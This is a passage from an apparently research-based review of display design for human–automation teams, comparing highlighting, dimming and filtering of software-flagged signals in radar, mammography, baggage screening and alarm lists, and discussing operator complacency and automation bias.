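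Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, compiled 758 Swedish mammograms, half of them with cancer. In ordinary screening, radiologists had caught 61% of these cancers and correctly cleared 98% of the healthy women. The study's own radiologists caught 81% but cleared only 67%, so they raised many more false alarms. They were different people and had no earlier images to compare, so the higher prevalence of cancer may not explain the whole change. When they read the mammograms again with marks from AI software set up for ordinary screening, they caught 75% and cleared 86%. With the marks, they found 16 cancers they had missed before but missed 39 they had found.

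These comparisons all involve much larger changes in prevalence than many filters produce. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) applied a risk-scoring model called Mirai to 114,229 past mammograms, of which 864, or 0.76%, were from women with cancer. Removing the lowest-scoring 36% would raise prevalence to 1.1%, and removing 75% would raise it to 2.2%. Evans and colleagues regarded a rise from 0.3% to 1% as too small to affect their results. The drop in missed cancers from 30% to 12% is therefore weak evidence of what a screening filter would achieve. The radar filter, which raises prevalence from 5% to 50%, is more likely to have a large effect.

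Rare kinds of signal also stay rare after filtering. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study in which people playing a baggage-screening game looked for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Detection rose with the logarithm of frequency, according to *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014). A filter that triples the frequency of an item found once in 3,000 bags raises it only to once in 1,000.

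Designers have few other ways to counter the effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that Wolfe and his colleagues tried seven, including forcing people to slow down and having them search in pairs, and that only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, though these also increased false alarms. Rewards may also help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rewarding targets unequally improved detection of the rare ones, although prevalence still mattered more than reward.

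### Signals that both the person and the software miss

The operators' detection rate without any software is the right value for *u* if the person and the software make unrelated errors, but a signal that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Bernstein and colleagues knew which cancers radiologists had caught when reading every mammogram without the software, so their data can be split by what the software would have done.

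| | Software removes 36% of mammograms | Software removes 75% of mammograms |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the software keeps | 815 | 641 |
| Radiologists had found | 686 (84%) | 575 (90%) |
| Cancers the software removes | 49 | 223 |
| Radiologists had found | 30 (61%) | 141 (63%) |

The radiologists had found 716 of the 864 cancers, or 83%. If their errors had been unrelated to the software's, they would have found 83% of the removed cancers too, but they found little more than 60%. With the stricter filter, the radiologists and the software missed the same 82 cancers, compared with the 38 expected if their errors were unrelated. Some of these cancers may have been too small to see at the time, since the study counted any that doctors diagnosed within a year.

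So *u* has to be estimated from the signals that the software misses. A designer who used 83% would overrate highlighting and overstate the harm from filtering, because the radiologists would have missed more than a third of the removed cancers anyway. Still, the milder filter would reduce the number of cancers found from 716 to 686 if the radiologists read no better than before. To make up the difference, they would have to find 30 of the 129 cancers they had overlooked among the mammograms the software keeps. The stricter filter would leave only 641 cancers to find, so even perfect reading could not reach 716.

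Bernstein and colleagues worked through a scenario in which the radiologists find a hypothetical 30% of the cancers they had overlooked, which would be enough for the milder filter. They say the true rate is unknown.

One reason for shared errors is that some signals are inherently hard to spot. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* reports an experiment in which people saw the same displays twice. In one condition, they missed the same target both times in 12.8% of cases, compared with the 6.8% expected from random lapses. Software working from the same faint image may well miss the target too. Highlighting has more of an advantage when the software uses a different sensor or has different weaknesses from the operator, because the operator can then catch more of what the software misses.

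### New kinds of signal

A single value of *a* is an average over all the kinds of signal in the test data. For a kind that the designers never considered, such as a new type of drone, *a* may be close to zero. People using the filtered display then find almost none of these signals, whereas people using the highlighted display still find a share *u*.

Even a few such signals can change which design misses fewer signals overall. With *a* at 0.95, filtering beat highlighting by less than one percentage point in the earlier example. Suppose the software misses every signal of some new kind, while operators can still find 40% of them on a full display. Filtering loses its advantage once the new kind makes up just over 2% of all signals. If it makes up 10%, operators find about 83% of all signals with highlighting and about 80% with filtering.

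Past cases can't supply the missing number because they don't include the new kind of signal. Checking a sample of discarded items will correct the estimate of *a*, but only after the new signals start to arrive. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission report of 2000 gives a similar reason for caution about suppressing alarms. Designers cannot anticipate every disturbance, so some hidden alarms may matter.

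### False alarms and unequal costs

The detection formulas don't count false alarms, so an operator who reported every aircraft as a threat would get a perfect score. The filtered radar screen limits false alarms to at most four, because it contains only four harmless aircraft, compared with 95 on the full display.

Comparing designs that differ in both misses and false alarms requires deciding how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. Fan, Thompson and colleagues (2023) did this in *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* for software that removes mammograms before a radiologist sees them. For American screening, they used an estimate from earlier research that correctly identifying a woman with cancer is worth 162 times as much as correctly clearing a healthy one. They estimated a ratio of 111 for European screening.

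Fan and colleagues applied the European ratio to Norwegian data. For every 10,000 examinations, ordinary screening recalled 320 women for further tests and found 61 cancers. If software had removed the 70% of cases it rated least suspicious, the same radiologists would have recalled 120 women and found 53 cancers, missing eight more cancers but avoiding 192 false alarms. The ratio treats 111 false alarms as equal to one missed cancer, so avoiding 192 makes up for fewer than two of the eight, and the filter does more harm than good. Removing only 30% would miss one more cancer than ordinary screening and avoid 59 false alarms, equal to about half a cancer. The calculation leaves out the time saved on reading, which Fan and colleagues say might make up for a small loss.

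The result depends on the ratio used to weigh misses against false alarms, which assumes that experienced radiologists already strike the best balance between the two errors. Bernstein and colleagues object that such values are hard to define and to justify ethically or economically. On a warship, avoiding false alarms could even matter more than avoiding misses, since a false alarm may lead the crew to shoot down an airliner.

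The calculation also reuses the radiologists' old readings, so it assumes that they would read the remaining cases exactly as before. Under that assumption, the filter can only lower the share of cancers found and raise the share of healthy women cleared. If radiologists did better with a shorter list, the real filter would do better than the simulated one. Fan and colleagues therefore treat the simulated result as a lower bound on the filter's benefit, but they say that shifts in the radiologists' decisions, and the correlation between those decisions and the software's, need separate attention.

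The relative severity of misses and false alarms also changes how an operator should treat unmarked items. If missing a threat is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the ideal *β* for green aircraft falls from 91 to 9.1, and the operator with a *d′* of 2 should detect 46% of the threats among them instead of 10%.

### Setting the threshold for the operator and the software together

The calculations so far have treated the four rates as separate, but the software's threshold affects them all. A lower threshold raises *a* but also produces more false marks, and operators who keep finding false marks begin to ignore the marks, so *c* falls. On a filtered display, a lower threshold lets more harmless items through, which lowers prevalence and is likely to reduce *f*.

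Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed signal detection by an automated monitor followed by a human one. In their model, the two monitors receive noisy evidence about the same events, and the noise is partly correlated. Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the automation the best balance of hits and false alarms on its own. Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold does not give the best performance for the pair, and that adjusting it to the operator's workload can greatly improve their performance.

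With highlighting, lowering the software's threshold can reduce overall detection. Suppose that a lower threshold raises *a* from 0.80 to 0.95, but the extra false marks reduce *c* from 0.90 to 0.75. If *u* stays at 0.40, detection falls from 80% to about 73%, even though the software catches more signals.

A high threshold is not always better. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, summarise Sorkin and Woods as showing that the pair may outperform the human alone only when the automation's false-alarm rate is fairly low. Their own experiments, published in 2007, had different results. Student pilots kept a cursor on target while watching a traffic display for aircraft on a collision course. For every 80 aircraft, the alerting system made ten misses and ten false alarms in one experiment, and four misses and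 16 false alarms in the second. In the second experiment, the pilots complied less with the alerts but judged conflicts more accurately and did better at the tracking task. They could check each alert against the traffic display, and because the system missed fewer conflicts, they had less need to watch the display when there was no alert.

The best threshold also differs between highlighting and filtering. Suppose a slightly lower threshold lets the software catch one more signal. On the highlighted display, the operator's chance of detecting that signal rises from *u* to *c*, or from 40% to 90% in the first example. On the filtered display, it rises from zero to 93%. This gain is almost twice as large, so the filter's threshold should usually be lower unless the extra items sharply reduce *f*. A trial that compares the two designs at a single threshold may therefore disadvantage one of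 them.

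## Marking and ranking items while everything stays on the screen

How a display marks signals affects the share of them that operators detect. A designer who leaves everything on the screen can choose among colour, brightness, order and graded levels of confidence.

Colour lets operators pick out a scattered group of items at a glance, but many displays already use it for something else. If a warship's display shows hostile aircraft in red and friendly ones in blue, red can't also stand for a high threat score. Dimming preserves the colours but makes symbols harder to read. Sorting items can show a full ranking rather than two groups. It suits lists but not maps, where position already shows an item's location.

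Graded marks show operators how confident the software is, but they can add clutter. *Task Mode* (2025) describes a tool that highlights parts of web pages more or less strongly according to their relevance to the user's task. Some users found the colour gradients helpful and others found them cluttered. They also disagreed about fading the irrelevant text.

Marks can show a property other than importance, such as altitude. In *Enhancing Air Traffic Displays via Perceptual Cues*, Palmer, Clausner and Kellman (2008) drew higher aircraft larger, darker or both, and left each aircraft's altitude printed beside it. Students looked for pairs on a collision course among two, seven or 12 aircraft. The cues improved accuracy, and in a second experiment with crowded displays they also improved speed. A collision course is a relation between two aircraft, so software that scored aircraft one at a time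 might remove one of the pair. Marking by altitude lets people compare aircraft at similar heights without anyone deciding beforehand which ones matter.

### The highlighting paradox

Highlighting does not always speed up search. In *Highlighting and Search Strategy Considerations in Computer-Generated Displays* (1987), Fisher and Tan noted that highlighting could make people take longer to find a target, at least when the display held few options. In 1989 they published a fuller account under the name "the highlighting paradox". People searched for a target digit among a handful of others, and sometimes the target was highlighted, sometimes another digit. The validity of highlighting is the share of highlighted displays in which the target is highlighted. According to Philipsen, some kinds of highlighting slowed people down at 50% validity, but colour did not.

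This is odd because 50% is far better than chance. With five digits, a randomly placed highlight would fall on the target only 20% of the time. The explanation lies partly in where people look first. A simple model shows how this works. Suppose a display has *n* items, one of them highlighted, and the highlighted item is the target with probability *v*. The searcher looks at one item at a time, starts with the highlighted one with probability *p*, and otherwise leaves it until last. The average number of looks is

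*L* = (*n* + 1)/2 − (2*p* − 1)(*nv* − 1)/2

The first term is the average without highlighting. The second is the saving from highlighting, which is positive if the highlighting is more accurate than chance and people look at the highlighted item first more than half the time. If they look at it first less than half the time, the saving becomes a loss that grows as the highlighting becomes more accurate.

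In *Fast Learning in a Simple Probabilistic Visual Environment* (2007), Tamborello and Byrne calculate search time from the number of looks, using ACT-R, a computer model of human cognition. In the model, each look takes 50 milliseconds to decide where to look and 85 to shift attention there. Choosing a key then takes 50 milliseconds and pressing it takes 120, so a search of *L* looks takes 170 + 135*L* milliseconds. With five digits and no highlighting, the average is three looks, or 575 milliseconds. When one digit is red and is the target half the time, the average falls to 474 milliseconds for people who always look at the red digit first, but rises to 626 for people who look at it first only a quarter of the time.

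The formula predicts the direction of highlighting's effect more reliably than its size. If the highlighting is never wrong and people always trust it, they should need one look and about 300 milliseconds. Tamborello and Byrne's volunteers averaged 602 milliseconds when the highlighting was never wrong. According to the formula, they looked at the red digit first only 45% of the time, which seems unlikely for a mark that was always right. Tamborello and Byrne suggest that people may have been doing something the model leaves out. Half the trials had no highlighting, which may also have discouraged people from relying on it. Highlighting would neither help nor slow a searcher who ignored colour rather than avoiding the red digit.

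People adjust to how accurate the marks are. In a second experiment, 109 students did the same task while the validity changed without warning, for example from 84% to 16%. Tamborello and Byrne measured reliance on the highlighting by how much slower people were when it was wrong than when it was right. When validity dropped sharply, this gap shrank by roughly 200 milliseconds. People adapted equally well whether the change came after 120 trials or 240. But they found the target on every trial, usually within a second, so they always knew whether the highlighting had been right. A radar operator may find this out much later or not at all.

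Real displays are larger and busier than five digits. In *Display Format and Highlighting Validity Effects on Search Performance*, Rudisill, O'Brien and colleagues (1991) repeated the test with two Space Shuttle screens, one for orbital manoeuvres and one for navigation relative to another object. They tested each screen in its existing, poor layout and in a version redesigned according to principles of good layout. On the existing screens, correct highlighting sped up search and incorrect highlighting did not slow it down. On the redesigned screens, highlighting made no reliable difference. A designer should therefore fix the layout before adding marks, since a good layout doesn't depend on software correctly predicting what the operator needs.

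Brightness that carries no information also seems to do little harm. In *The Effect of Symbology Location and Format on Attentional Deployment*, Johnson, Liao and Tse (2003) showed eight students a cockpit traffic display with nine aircraft, about half of them bright. The target was as likely to be dim as bright, and its brightness did not affect how quickly the students found it. They were fastest when it was near the centre of the screen. People can learn to ignore a mark that is useless, and the students may have done so with brightness. The study did not test colour or blinking, which may be harder to ignore.

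### Colour, brightness and removal on maps

Maps are different because users often have to combine several kinds of information. A soldier may need to know where the troops are, which roads they could use and where those roads cross a river. Hiding the rivers makes the troops easier to find, but the soldier can no longer see where the river crossings are.

Wickens, Kroft and Yeh (2000), in *Data Base Overlay in Electronic Map Design*, compared several ways of presenting information on aviation and battlefield maps, including highlighting and a display that users could declutter themselves. Response times rose steadily with clutter, and highlighting generally helped. Yeh and Wickens (2001) then used battlefield maps with five classes of information to compare colour coding, intensity coding and the removal of whole classes by key press. Some questions required people to focus on one class,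 and others required them to combine several. Retrieving hidden classes took time, and this delay outweighed the benefit of a less cluttered map.

Bringing hidden layers back can quickly use up the time saved by hiding them. Suppose hiding roads and rivers saves half a second on each question about troops alone, but bringing them back takes two seconds. Hiding them then saves time overall only if fewer than one question in five needs them. Software that correctly guessed which layers the user needed would avoid the key presses, but the user would have to notice when it guessed wrong.

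Differences in brightness can avoid this trade-off. In *The role of highlighting in visual search through maps*, Martens, Wickens and colleagues (2004) gave people a vehicle-dispatching task using a map that showed both vehicles and destinations. They varied the brightness of the vehicles in one experiment and of the destinations in the other. Some questions concerned only vehicles or only destinations, and others required both. People did best on both kinds of question when one set was dim and the other fairly bright. The difference in brightness let them separate the two sets while keeping both visible, so nobody had to predict which question would come next.

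### Dimming in a naval air defence task

*Heuristic automation for decluttering tactical displays* (St. John, Smallman and colleagues, 2005) reports the experiment closest to the warship example. In it, 27 experienced U.S. Navy users monitored a crowded airspace and carried out defensive responses against serious threats. An algorithm continuously assessed how threatening each aircraft was and dimmed the symbols of the less threatening ones. The researchers compared this display with one that kept every symbol at its normal brightness.

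Dimming improved the timeliness of responses to threatening aircraft by 25%. It helped most with threats near the edges of the display, where Johnson and colleagues' students had also been slow to find targets. In an earlier report of the experiment, St. John, Manes and colleagues (2004) also reported that users paid more attention to threats with dimming. Of the 27 participants, 25 preferred the display with dimming.

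Users checked some of the dimmed aircraft themselves rather than simply accepting the algorithm's assessments. Dimming had very little effect on which aircraft they judged to be serious threats, so the gain was mainly in speed.

The experiment did not include a display with the less threatening aircraft removed, so it can't show that dimming is better than filtering. Spot checks also don't prove that users would have caught every threat the algorithm dimmed by mistake, since people can neglect unmarked items even while checking a few of them. The result also depends on how many symbols the algorithm dims. Feher's *GeoPlot Declutter Interface Usability Evaluation* describes a Navy experiment that treated this as a separate design choice and compared a medium cut-off with a high one.

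### Alarm lists in order of priority or time

Alarm lists in process plants often run in time order, which can help an operator trace a fault to its source by showing which alarm came first. But during an upset, the list moves while the operator is reading it. Chemical Processing's *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays* describes important alarms scrolling off the page while the operator is looking elsewhere. Grouping the list by priority keeps important alarms together but breaks up the sequence of events.

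Uhack (2010), in *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards*, compared the two kinds of list with 39 volunteers at Louisiana State University, who ran a simulated pipeline. Alarms arrived at five rates, from one to 20 every ten minutes. According to Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* (2010), performance was almost identical at the four lowest rates. It fell at 20 alarms, but at that rate the volunteers did about 40% better with the list grouped by priority. They dealt with important alarms sooner by leaving the less important ones for longer. Harvey, Uhack and Bégat (2015), in an article with the same title as Uhack's study, recommended grouped lists and no more than one alarm a minute.

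Professionals gained less from the grouped list than students did. *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (Buddaraju, 2011) tested 25 pipeline and refinery operators in hour-long sessions. They responded faster on average with the grouped list, but the difference was not statistically significant. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* points to a difference in alarm priority. A third of the students' alarms were high priority, compared with 5% of the professionals'. The professionals therefore saw only one or two high-priority alarms in ten minutes even when they faced 30 alarms, while the students saw about three when they faced ten. The professionals were also about twice as fast as the students when both groups faced 20 alarms in ten minutes.

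Another explanation is that the professionals usually had time to deal with the whole list. At 15 alarms every ten minutes, they took 19 seconds on each, or less than five minutes in total. At 30 alarms, they took almost 26 seconds on each, or about 13 minutes of work every ten minutes, and a queue formed. Ranking should help most then, because some alarms have to wait. But Buddaraju ran the highest rate only with the grouped list, so we can't tell from the experiment whether operators would have done worse with a list in time order.

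Preference is a poor guide to which list to use. Automation World reported that operators often ask for time order, yet 80% of the professionals who tried both lists in the later study preferred the grouped one. The equipment suppliers ABB and Emerson considered a list that would use time order when there were few alarms and priority order when there were many. Operators could then see the sequence when they had time to use it, but the order would change just as they became busy. The layout of the groups also matters. Datta (2014), in *Effect of different alarm interfaces on controller response*, tested 31 people with both lists and a revised version of the grouped one, and the revised version gave the best average times and accuracy.

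### Likelihood alarms

A yes-or-no alarm sounds the same for a borderline reading as for an obvious fault. A likelihood alarm has several levels, such as a yellow warning for a possible fault and a red alarm for a probable one. The extra levels matter most when the threshold is low and most alarms are false, because operators then begin to ignore them.

Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (2014), compared a yes-or-no alarm with a graded system while people also worked on another task. The yes-or-no alarm was right 43% of the time, and people responded to about 70% of its alerts. The graded system divided the same alerts into red alarms, which were right 88% of the time, and warnings, which were right 29% of the time. People responded to 99% of the red alarms and 31% of the warnings. They ignored more alerts overall than with the yes-or-no alarm,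 but mostly the ones that were likely to be false.

In a second experiment, reported in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014), 44 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They calculated orders for chemicals while deciding whether to repair containers that the alarm system had flagged. They could not inspect the containers themselves. Of every 100 containers, 30 were faulty, and each system produced 68 alerts, about 29 of them correct. The table shows how many alerts the students responded to and what those responses would achieve on average, given how often each kind of alert was correct.

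| Alarm system | Alerts answered, out of 68 | Expected faulty containers repaired | Expected needless repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no | 38 | 16 | 22 |
| Three-stage | 28 | 18 | 10 |
| Four-stage | 29 | 20 | 9 |

Wiczorek and colleagues found significantly fewer needless repairs with both graded systems, but no significant difference in misses. They could expect at most four more faulty containers to be repaired, and an experiment with about 15 students per system could easily have failed to detect that gain. A buyer can reasonably expect graded alarms to reduce wasted work, but has less reason to expect fewer misses.

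The fourth stage may not have added much either. Students responded to 12 of the 18 amber warnings but only one of the 34 yellow ones, so they treated yellow almost like green. A yes-or-no alarm with a higher threshold might have had the same effect. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey tested this in *Do We Really Need More Stages?* and found that such an alarm led to the fewest combined misses by person and machine, even though the alarm itself missed more. People took it seriously enough to offset those extra misses. Wickens and Colcombe likewise found that their student pilots did no better with three alert levels than with two.

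Graded alarms have a clearer advantage when operators can check the raw data. In Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment, being able to check improved decisions about alerts with both designs. Checking hurt people's performance on their other task with the yes-or-no alarm, but not with the graded alarm, which has levels that operators can use to decide which alerts are worth checking.

### Experiments that compare marking with removal

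Few experiments have compared marking with removal. In one, reported in *Visual Search and Decluttering in Tactical Situation Displays*, 15 Air Force pilots searched a cockpit display with the less important symbols dimmed, reduced to dots, shrunk or removed. The pilots were faster and more accurate with all four methods than with the cluttered display. The researchers then fitted a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as evidence accumulating until there is enough to respond. Dimming gave the best search performance under this model.

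That is encouraging for dimming, though the ranking comes from the model and from only 15 pilots. It is clearer that pilots could get the benefit of less clutter without having the symbols removed. The experiment measured how well they found targets, so it does not show what would happen if the software removed the target itself.

Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, compared marking images with hiding them in baggage screening. Eighteen graduate students viewed X-ray images of bags, 30% of which contained a forbidden item such as a knife. Each student worked with software that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and knew its accuracy. The software gave yes-or-no advice, graded advice with four levels, or yes-or-no advice with the "safe" images hidden.

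The better kind of advice depended on the software's accuracy. When the software was right 90% of the time, students using graded advice had an average *d′* of 1.87, compared with about 2.8 for yes-or-no advice and 2.56 for the software alone. Zhou suggests that the extra levels of advice confused people when the software was nearly always right. At the two lower levels of accuracy, the difference was not significant. Each accuracy level had only six students, so the result at 90% needs repeating before designers rely on it.

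Zhou compared the hidden-image design with the others only on trust, because hiding images changes which decisions the person makes. Students considered hiding images unacceptable when the software was least accurate. With the most accurate software, they rated it highest on all five measures of trust, although only one of those differences was significant. Even that software hid three of every 30 forbidden items, so the students' trust is weak evidence of whether hiding images was safe.

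*FocusAdapt* (2026) examines clutter in physical surroundings as part of work on diminished reality, which removes real objects from a user's view. Participants arranged a room and assembled blocks under high, partial or low clutter. Partial and low clutter both reduced mental demand and completion time compared with high clutter. Participants also looked more at relevant objects in four of the subtasks under low clutter, and in one under partial clutter. They still wanted control over what disappeared, and asked to keep some objects that were irrelevant to the task but gave context or had another use. Because removing only some of the clutter helped, a designer can start by removing the items least likely to matter.

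### When clutter makes marking insufficient

Once items are marked, removing the unmarked ones helps only if they cover the marked items, draw the user's attention or take time to check.

A dimmed symbol takes up as much room as a bright one, and its label can still cover the altitude of the aircraft beside it. Shrinking symbols to dots or hiding their labels until the operator points at them frees space and keeps every aircraft on the map. If the symbols still overlap at the scale the operator needs, the display has to leave something out. Pilots sometimes switch off a moving map they find too cluttered, and then they lose the marked items as well.

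Clutter can also slow search when nothing overlaps. *Which emphasis technique to use?* reports an experiment in which 48 people searched for emphasised items at three levels of clutter. They were slower with more clutter, but clutter accounted for less than 1% of the variation in search times. An effect that small would rarely justify removing data, though an operator who repeats the search all day on a much busier display may lose more time.

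Marking too many items is a separate problem. If a lower threshold turns 40 of the 100 aircraft red, inspecting them at three seconds each takes two minutes, and removing the other 60 from the screen doesn't shorten that. Ranking the 40 would help the operator start with the most urgent but would not reduce the total work, which was the refinery operators' difficulty at the highest alarm rate. If every item needs a response, the only remedies are fewer items, faster handling or more people, which is why control rooms turn to suppression.

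Before removing items from a display, a designer can test whether dimming them would work as well. Operators can search for the same marked targets on three versions of the screen, with the other items at normal brightness, dimmed or removed. If they are as fast and accurate with the other items dimmed as with them removed, removal would hide signals without improving the search.

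## Checking whether operators still look at unmarked items

Highlighting leaves every aircraft on the screen, so an operator can in principle find a threat that the software missed, but only by looking at that aircraft in time and recognising it as a threat. If *e* is the chance of examining an unmarked signal and *d* is the chance of recognising it once examined, operators find a share *u* = *ed* of the unmarked signals. The value of *e* depends on what else the operator has to do when the display uses highlighting, and is zero when it uses filtering.

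Suppose the radar operator spends 90 seconds of every two minutes on the red aircraft and other duties, leaving 30 seconds for the green ones. At three seconds each, the operator can examine ten green aircraft every two minutes. The aircraft that turned towards the ship took 12 minutes to arrive, enough time to examine 60 of the 92. Even a methodical operator therefore has only a 65% chance of examining that aircraft. If the operator recognises 80% of the threats they examine, *u* is 0.52. It will be lower if the red symbols also make the operator less inclined to look at the green ones.

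### Important targets beside a cue

Much of the evidence comes from experiments with cues, marks such as arrows that direct attention to a likely target. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, asked eight civilians and eight Army personnel to search hilly terrain projected on the walls of a room. Participants wore glasses that imitated a helmet-mounted display, with symbols laid over the view. They looked for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines while watching a bar on the display and pressing a button whenever it grew past a marker. An arrow pointed towards every tank and half the mines but never towards a soldier, and it was always accurate.

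On a tenth of the trials, a nuclear device also appeared, within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier. The researchers told participants that reporting the device took precedence, and they drew it with more contrast than the other targets. The arrow pointed to tanks but never to soldiers or the device. Participants found nearly all the tanks and soldiers. They found the device on 72% of trials when it was near a soldier, but on only 53% when it was near a tank.

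Part of that drop may come from the experiment's rule that each trial ended with the first report. A participant who followed the arrow and reported the tank had no chance to find the device afterwards, whereas a radar operator who has dealt with a red aircraft can keep looking. When participants did report the device near a tank, they took slightly less time than they usually took to report a tank, so they had probably noticed the device before they reached the tank. Tanks and soldiers also look different, which may have affected how people searched around them.

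Even with the arrow, participants found more than half of the devices. They would have found none on a display that showed only the targets the software had picked, so the experiment supports highlighting over filtering for targets that the software misses. The results also mean that a designer who measures *u* without marks on the screen will probably overestimate it.

Yeh and Wickens varied the reliability of the cue in *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001). Sixteen military personnel flew an uncrewed aircraft and searched for camouflaged targets, with cues that were right either every time or 75% of the time. The cues again helped them find expected targets and drew their attention away from unexpected ones. Both effects were smaller with the less reliable cue. Yeh's dissertation, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (2000), also found that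 people detected more of the unexpected targets beside a cued object when the cue was only partly reliable.

Operators may watch unmarked items less as the software improves, but they won't necessarily miss more signals overall. If the software catches 80% of signals and operators find 40% of the rest, they miss 12% of all signals among the unmarked items. If the software catches 95% and operators ignore the unmarked items, they miss 5%. Ignoring unmarked items does more harm when a new kind of signal arrives that the software doesn't mark, because operators have stopped looking where it would appear.

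More recent experiments give weaker evidence of neglect. *Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (Warden, 2024) reports three, using a wide desktop display, an augmented-reality headset and virtual reality. People searched for a routine target that was sometimes cued and a less expected but more important target that was never cued. Cues made the searches more efficient, and people showed only a trend towards missing the important target. Designers should measure the loss on their own display rather than assume the 19 percentage points that Yeh and colleagues found.

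### Following marks that are wrong

Software can also mark the wrong item, and operators may then accept it without examining it properly. Conejo (1998), in *The Effects of Highlighting, Validity, and Feature Type on Air-to-Ground Target Acquisition*, had 18 private pilots fly 20 simulated approaches to targets such as a particular hill. Before each approach, they read a description of the target and studied a map. In flight, they used a moving map that sometimes highlighted an object in red. The highlighted object was the target 60% of the time and a similar object nearby the rest of the time. Pilots were told in the instructions that the highlighting could be wrong, but not how often.

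Correct highlighting did not significantly improve the pilots' accuracy or speed. Wrong highlighting made them less accurate but not significantly less confident. Conejo had recorded their confidence to test whether pilots deferred to the map because they doubted their own judgement or because they trusted the highlighting too much. Pilots who doubted themselves should have been unsure as well as inaccurate, but these pilots were sure, which points to too much trust. However, they received no feedback, so they couldn't learn how often the highlighting was wrong. Some may also have checked the marked object and mistaken it for the right one, which it resembled.

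When the highlighting was wrong, the pilots scored no better on approaches where the correct target was visible than on those where it was missing from the scene. The comparison is not exact, because pilots were supposed to abort when the target was missing rather than choose another object. But it suggests that showing raw data does little to help people who have already settled on a marked object.

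Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, found that the most effective cue was also among the most blindly followed. Students wearing an augmented-reality headset studied a picture of an object built from coloured blocks for five seconds, then searched a room for it among 48 objects. They had an arrow pointing to the target, a small map marking its position, a picture of it that stayed in view, or no help. For half of the 56 students, the cue was wrong on 17% of trials. On those trials, it indicated a lookalike, the target was absent, and the correct response was to select a separate block that meant "not present". The instructions warned these students not to rely fully on the cues.

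Students answered correctly 89% of the time when the arrow was right and 13% when it was wrong. With the picture, the figures were 80% and 43%. The map failed in almost the same way as the arrow. Students took longer with every kind of wrong cue, so they seem to have had some doubts, but they usually followed the arrow anyway. The picture probably helped because they could compare it with the object in front of them, whereas with the arrow they had to rely on memory. However, students with the picture took longer to find the target than students with no cue.

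The arrow was still the better aid overall. With one cue in six wrong, these rates give 76% correct answers with the arrow and 74% with the picture, compared with about 65% for students with no cue. If people behaved the same way but the cue were wrong more than about 23% of the time, the picture would lead to more correct answers than the arrow. The 23% figure is rough because each student saw only two wrong cues of each type.

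Filtering does not prevent this kind of error. If a filter lets a lookalike through, the operator sees the same false target and has fewer other objects to compare it with.

### Why operators stop checking

Besides complacency, researchers describe automation bias, a tendency to follow a machine's advice without weighing other evidence. It can lead to omission errors, in which people fail to act because the software didn't prompt them, as when a radar operator overlooks a threat because its symbol is green. It can also lead to commission errors, in which people act on wrong advice, as Conejo's pilots did.

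Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed research on complacency and automation bias and argued that attention is central to both. People with several tasks give less attention to the one a machine is handling. Usually nothing goes wrong, which confirms their sense that it is safe to look elsewhere. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

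An earlier experiment showed that people miss more automation failures when they have other tasks to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while automation monitored the engines. Participants caught about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. People whose only task was to monitor the engines caught nearly all of them.

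*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes a model that predicts where people look. People are more likely to look at part of a display the more salient it is, the more they expect to happen there and the more valuable the task it serves. They are less likely to look the more effort it takes to move their attention there. A green aircraft among red ones has low salience, and an operator who has rarely found a threat among the green ones expects little from it. Looking at it has high value if it turns out to be a threat, but that value has to outweigh the low salience and low expectation. Dimming the aircraft lowers its salience further, and suppressing it increases the effort needed to look at it.

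People can look at information without taking in what it means. Parasuraman and Manzey drew on experiments in which this happened. Participants called up all the information they needed to reject wrong advice, then followed the advice anyway. A log of the screens an operator opened, or a recording of where they looked, can therefore overstate how much they checked.

An operator with little time and fairly reliable software ought to look at the red aircraft more often than the green ones. Before calling that complacent, an investigator would need to work out how often the operator should have checked, given the software's error rate, how serious a miss would be and the other work to be done. Few experiments set such a standard. Designers can still use their results to estimate how many signals people will miss, whether or not the operators are at fault.

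### Prompts in medical images

Radiologists have used computer-aided detection software for decades. It marks suspicious areas of a mammogram or other scan and leaves the rest of the image visible, so a radiologist can still find a cancer that the software did not mark.

In *Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) tested whether readers still look at unmarked areas of a mammogram. Twenty readers judged 60 sets of mammograms with prompts from the software, and 19 others judged the same sets without them. Thirty of the sets contained cancer, and the software's output was wrong for half of these. Readers with prompts found a smaller share of the cancers, and the difference was greatest for cancers that the software had failed to prompt correctly. The two groups were different people, and the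 researchers deliberately included far more software errors than would occur in a clinic. The overall drop in detection therefore doesn't carry over to ordinary screening, though the drop for unprompted cancers might.

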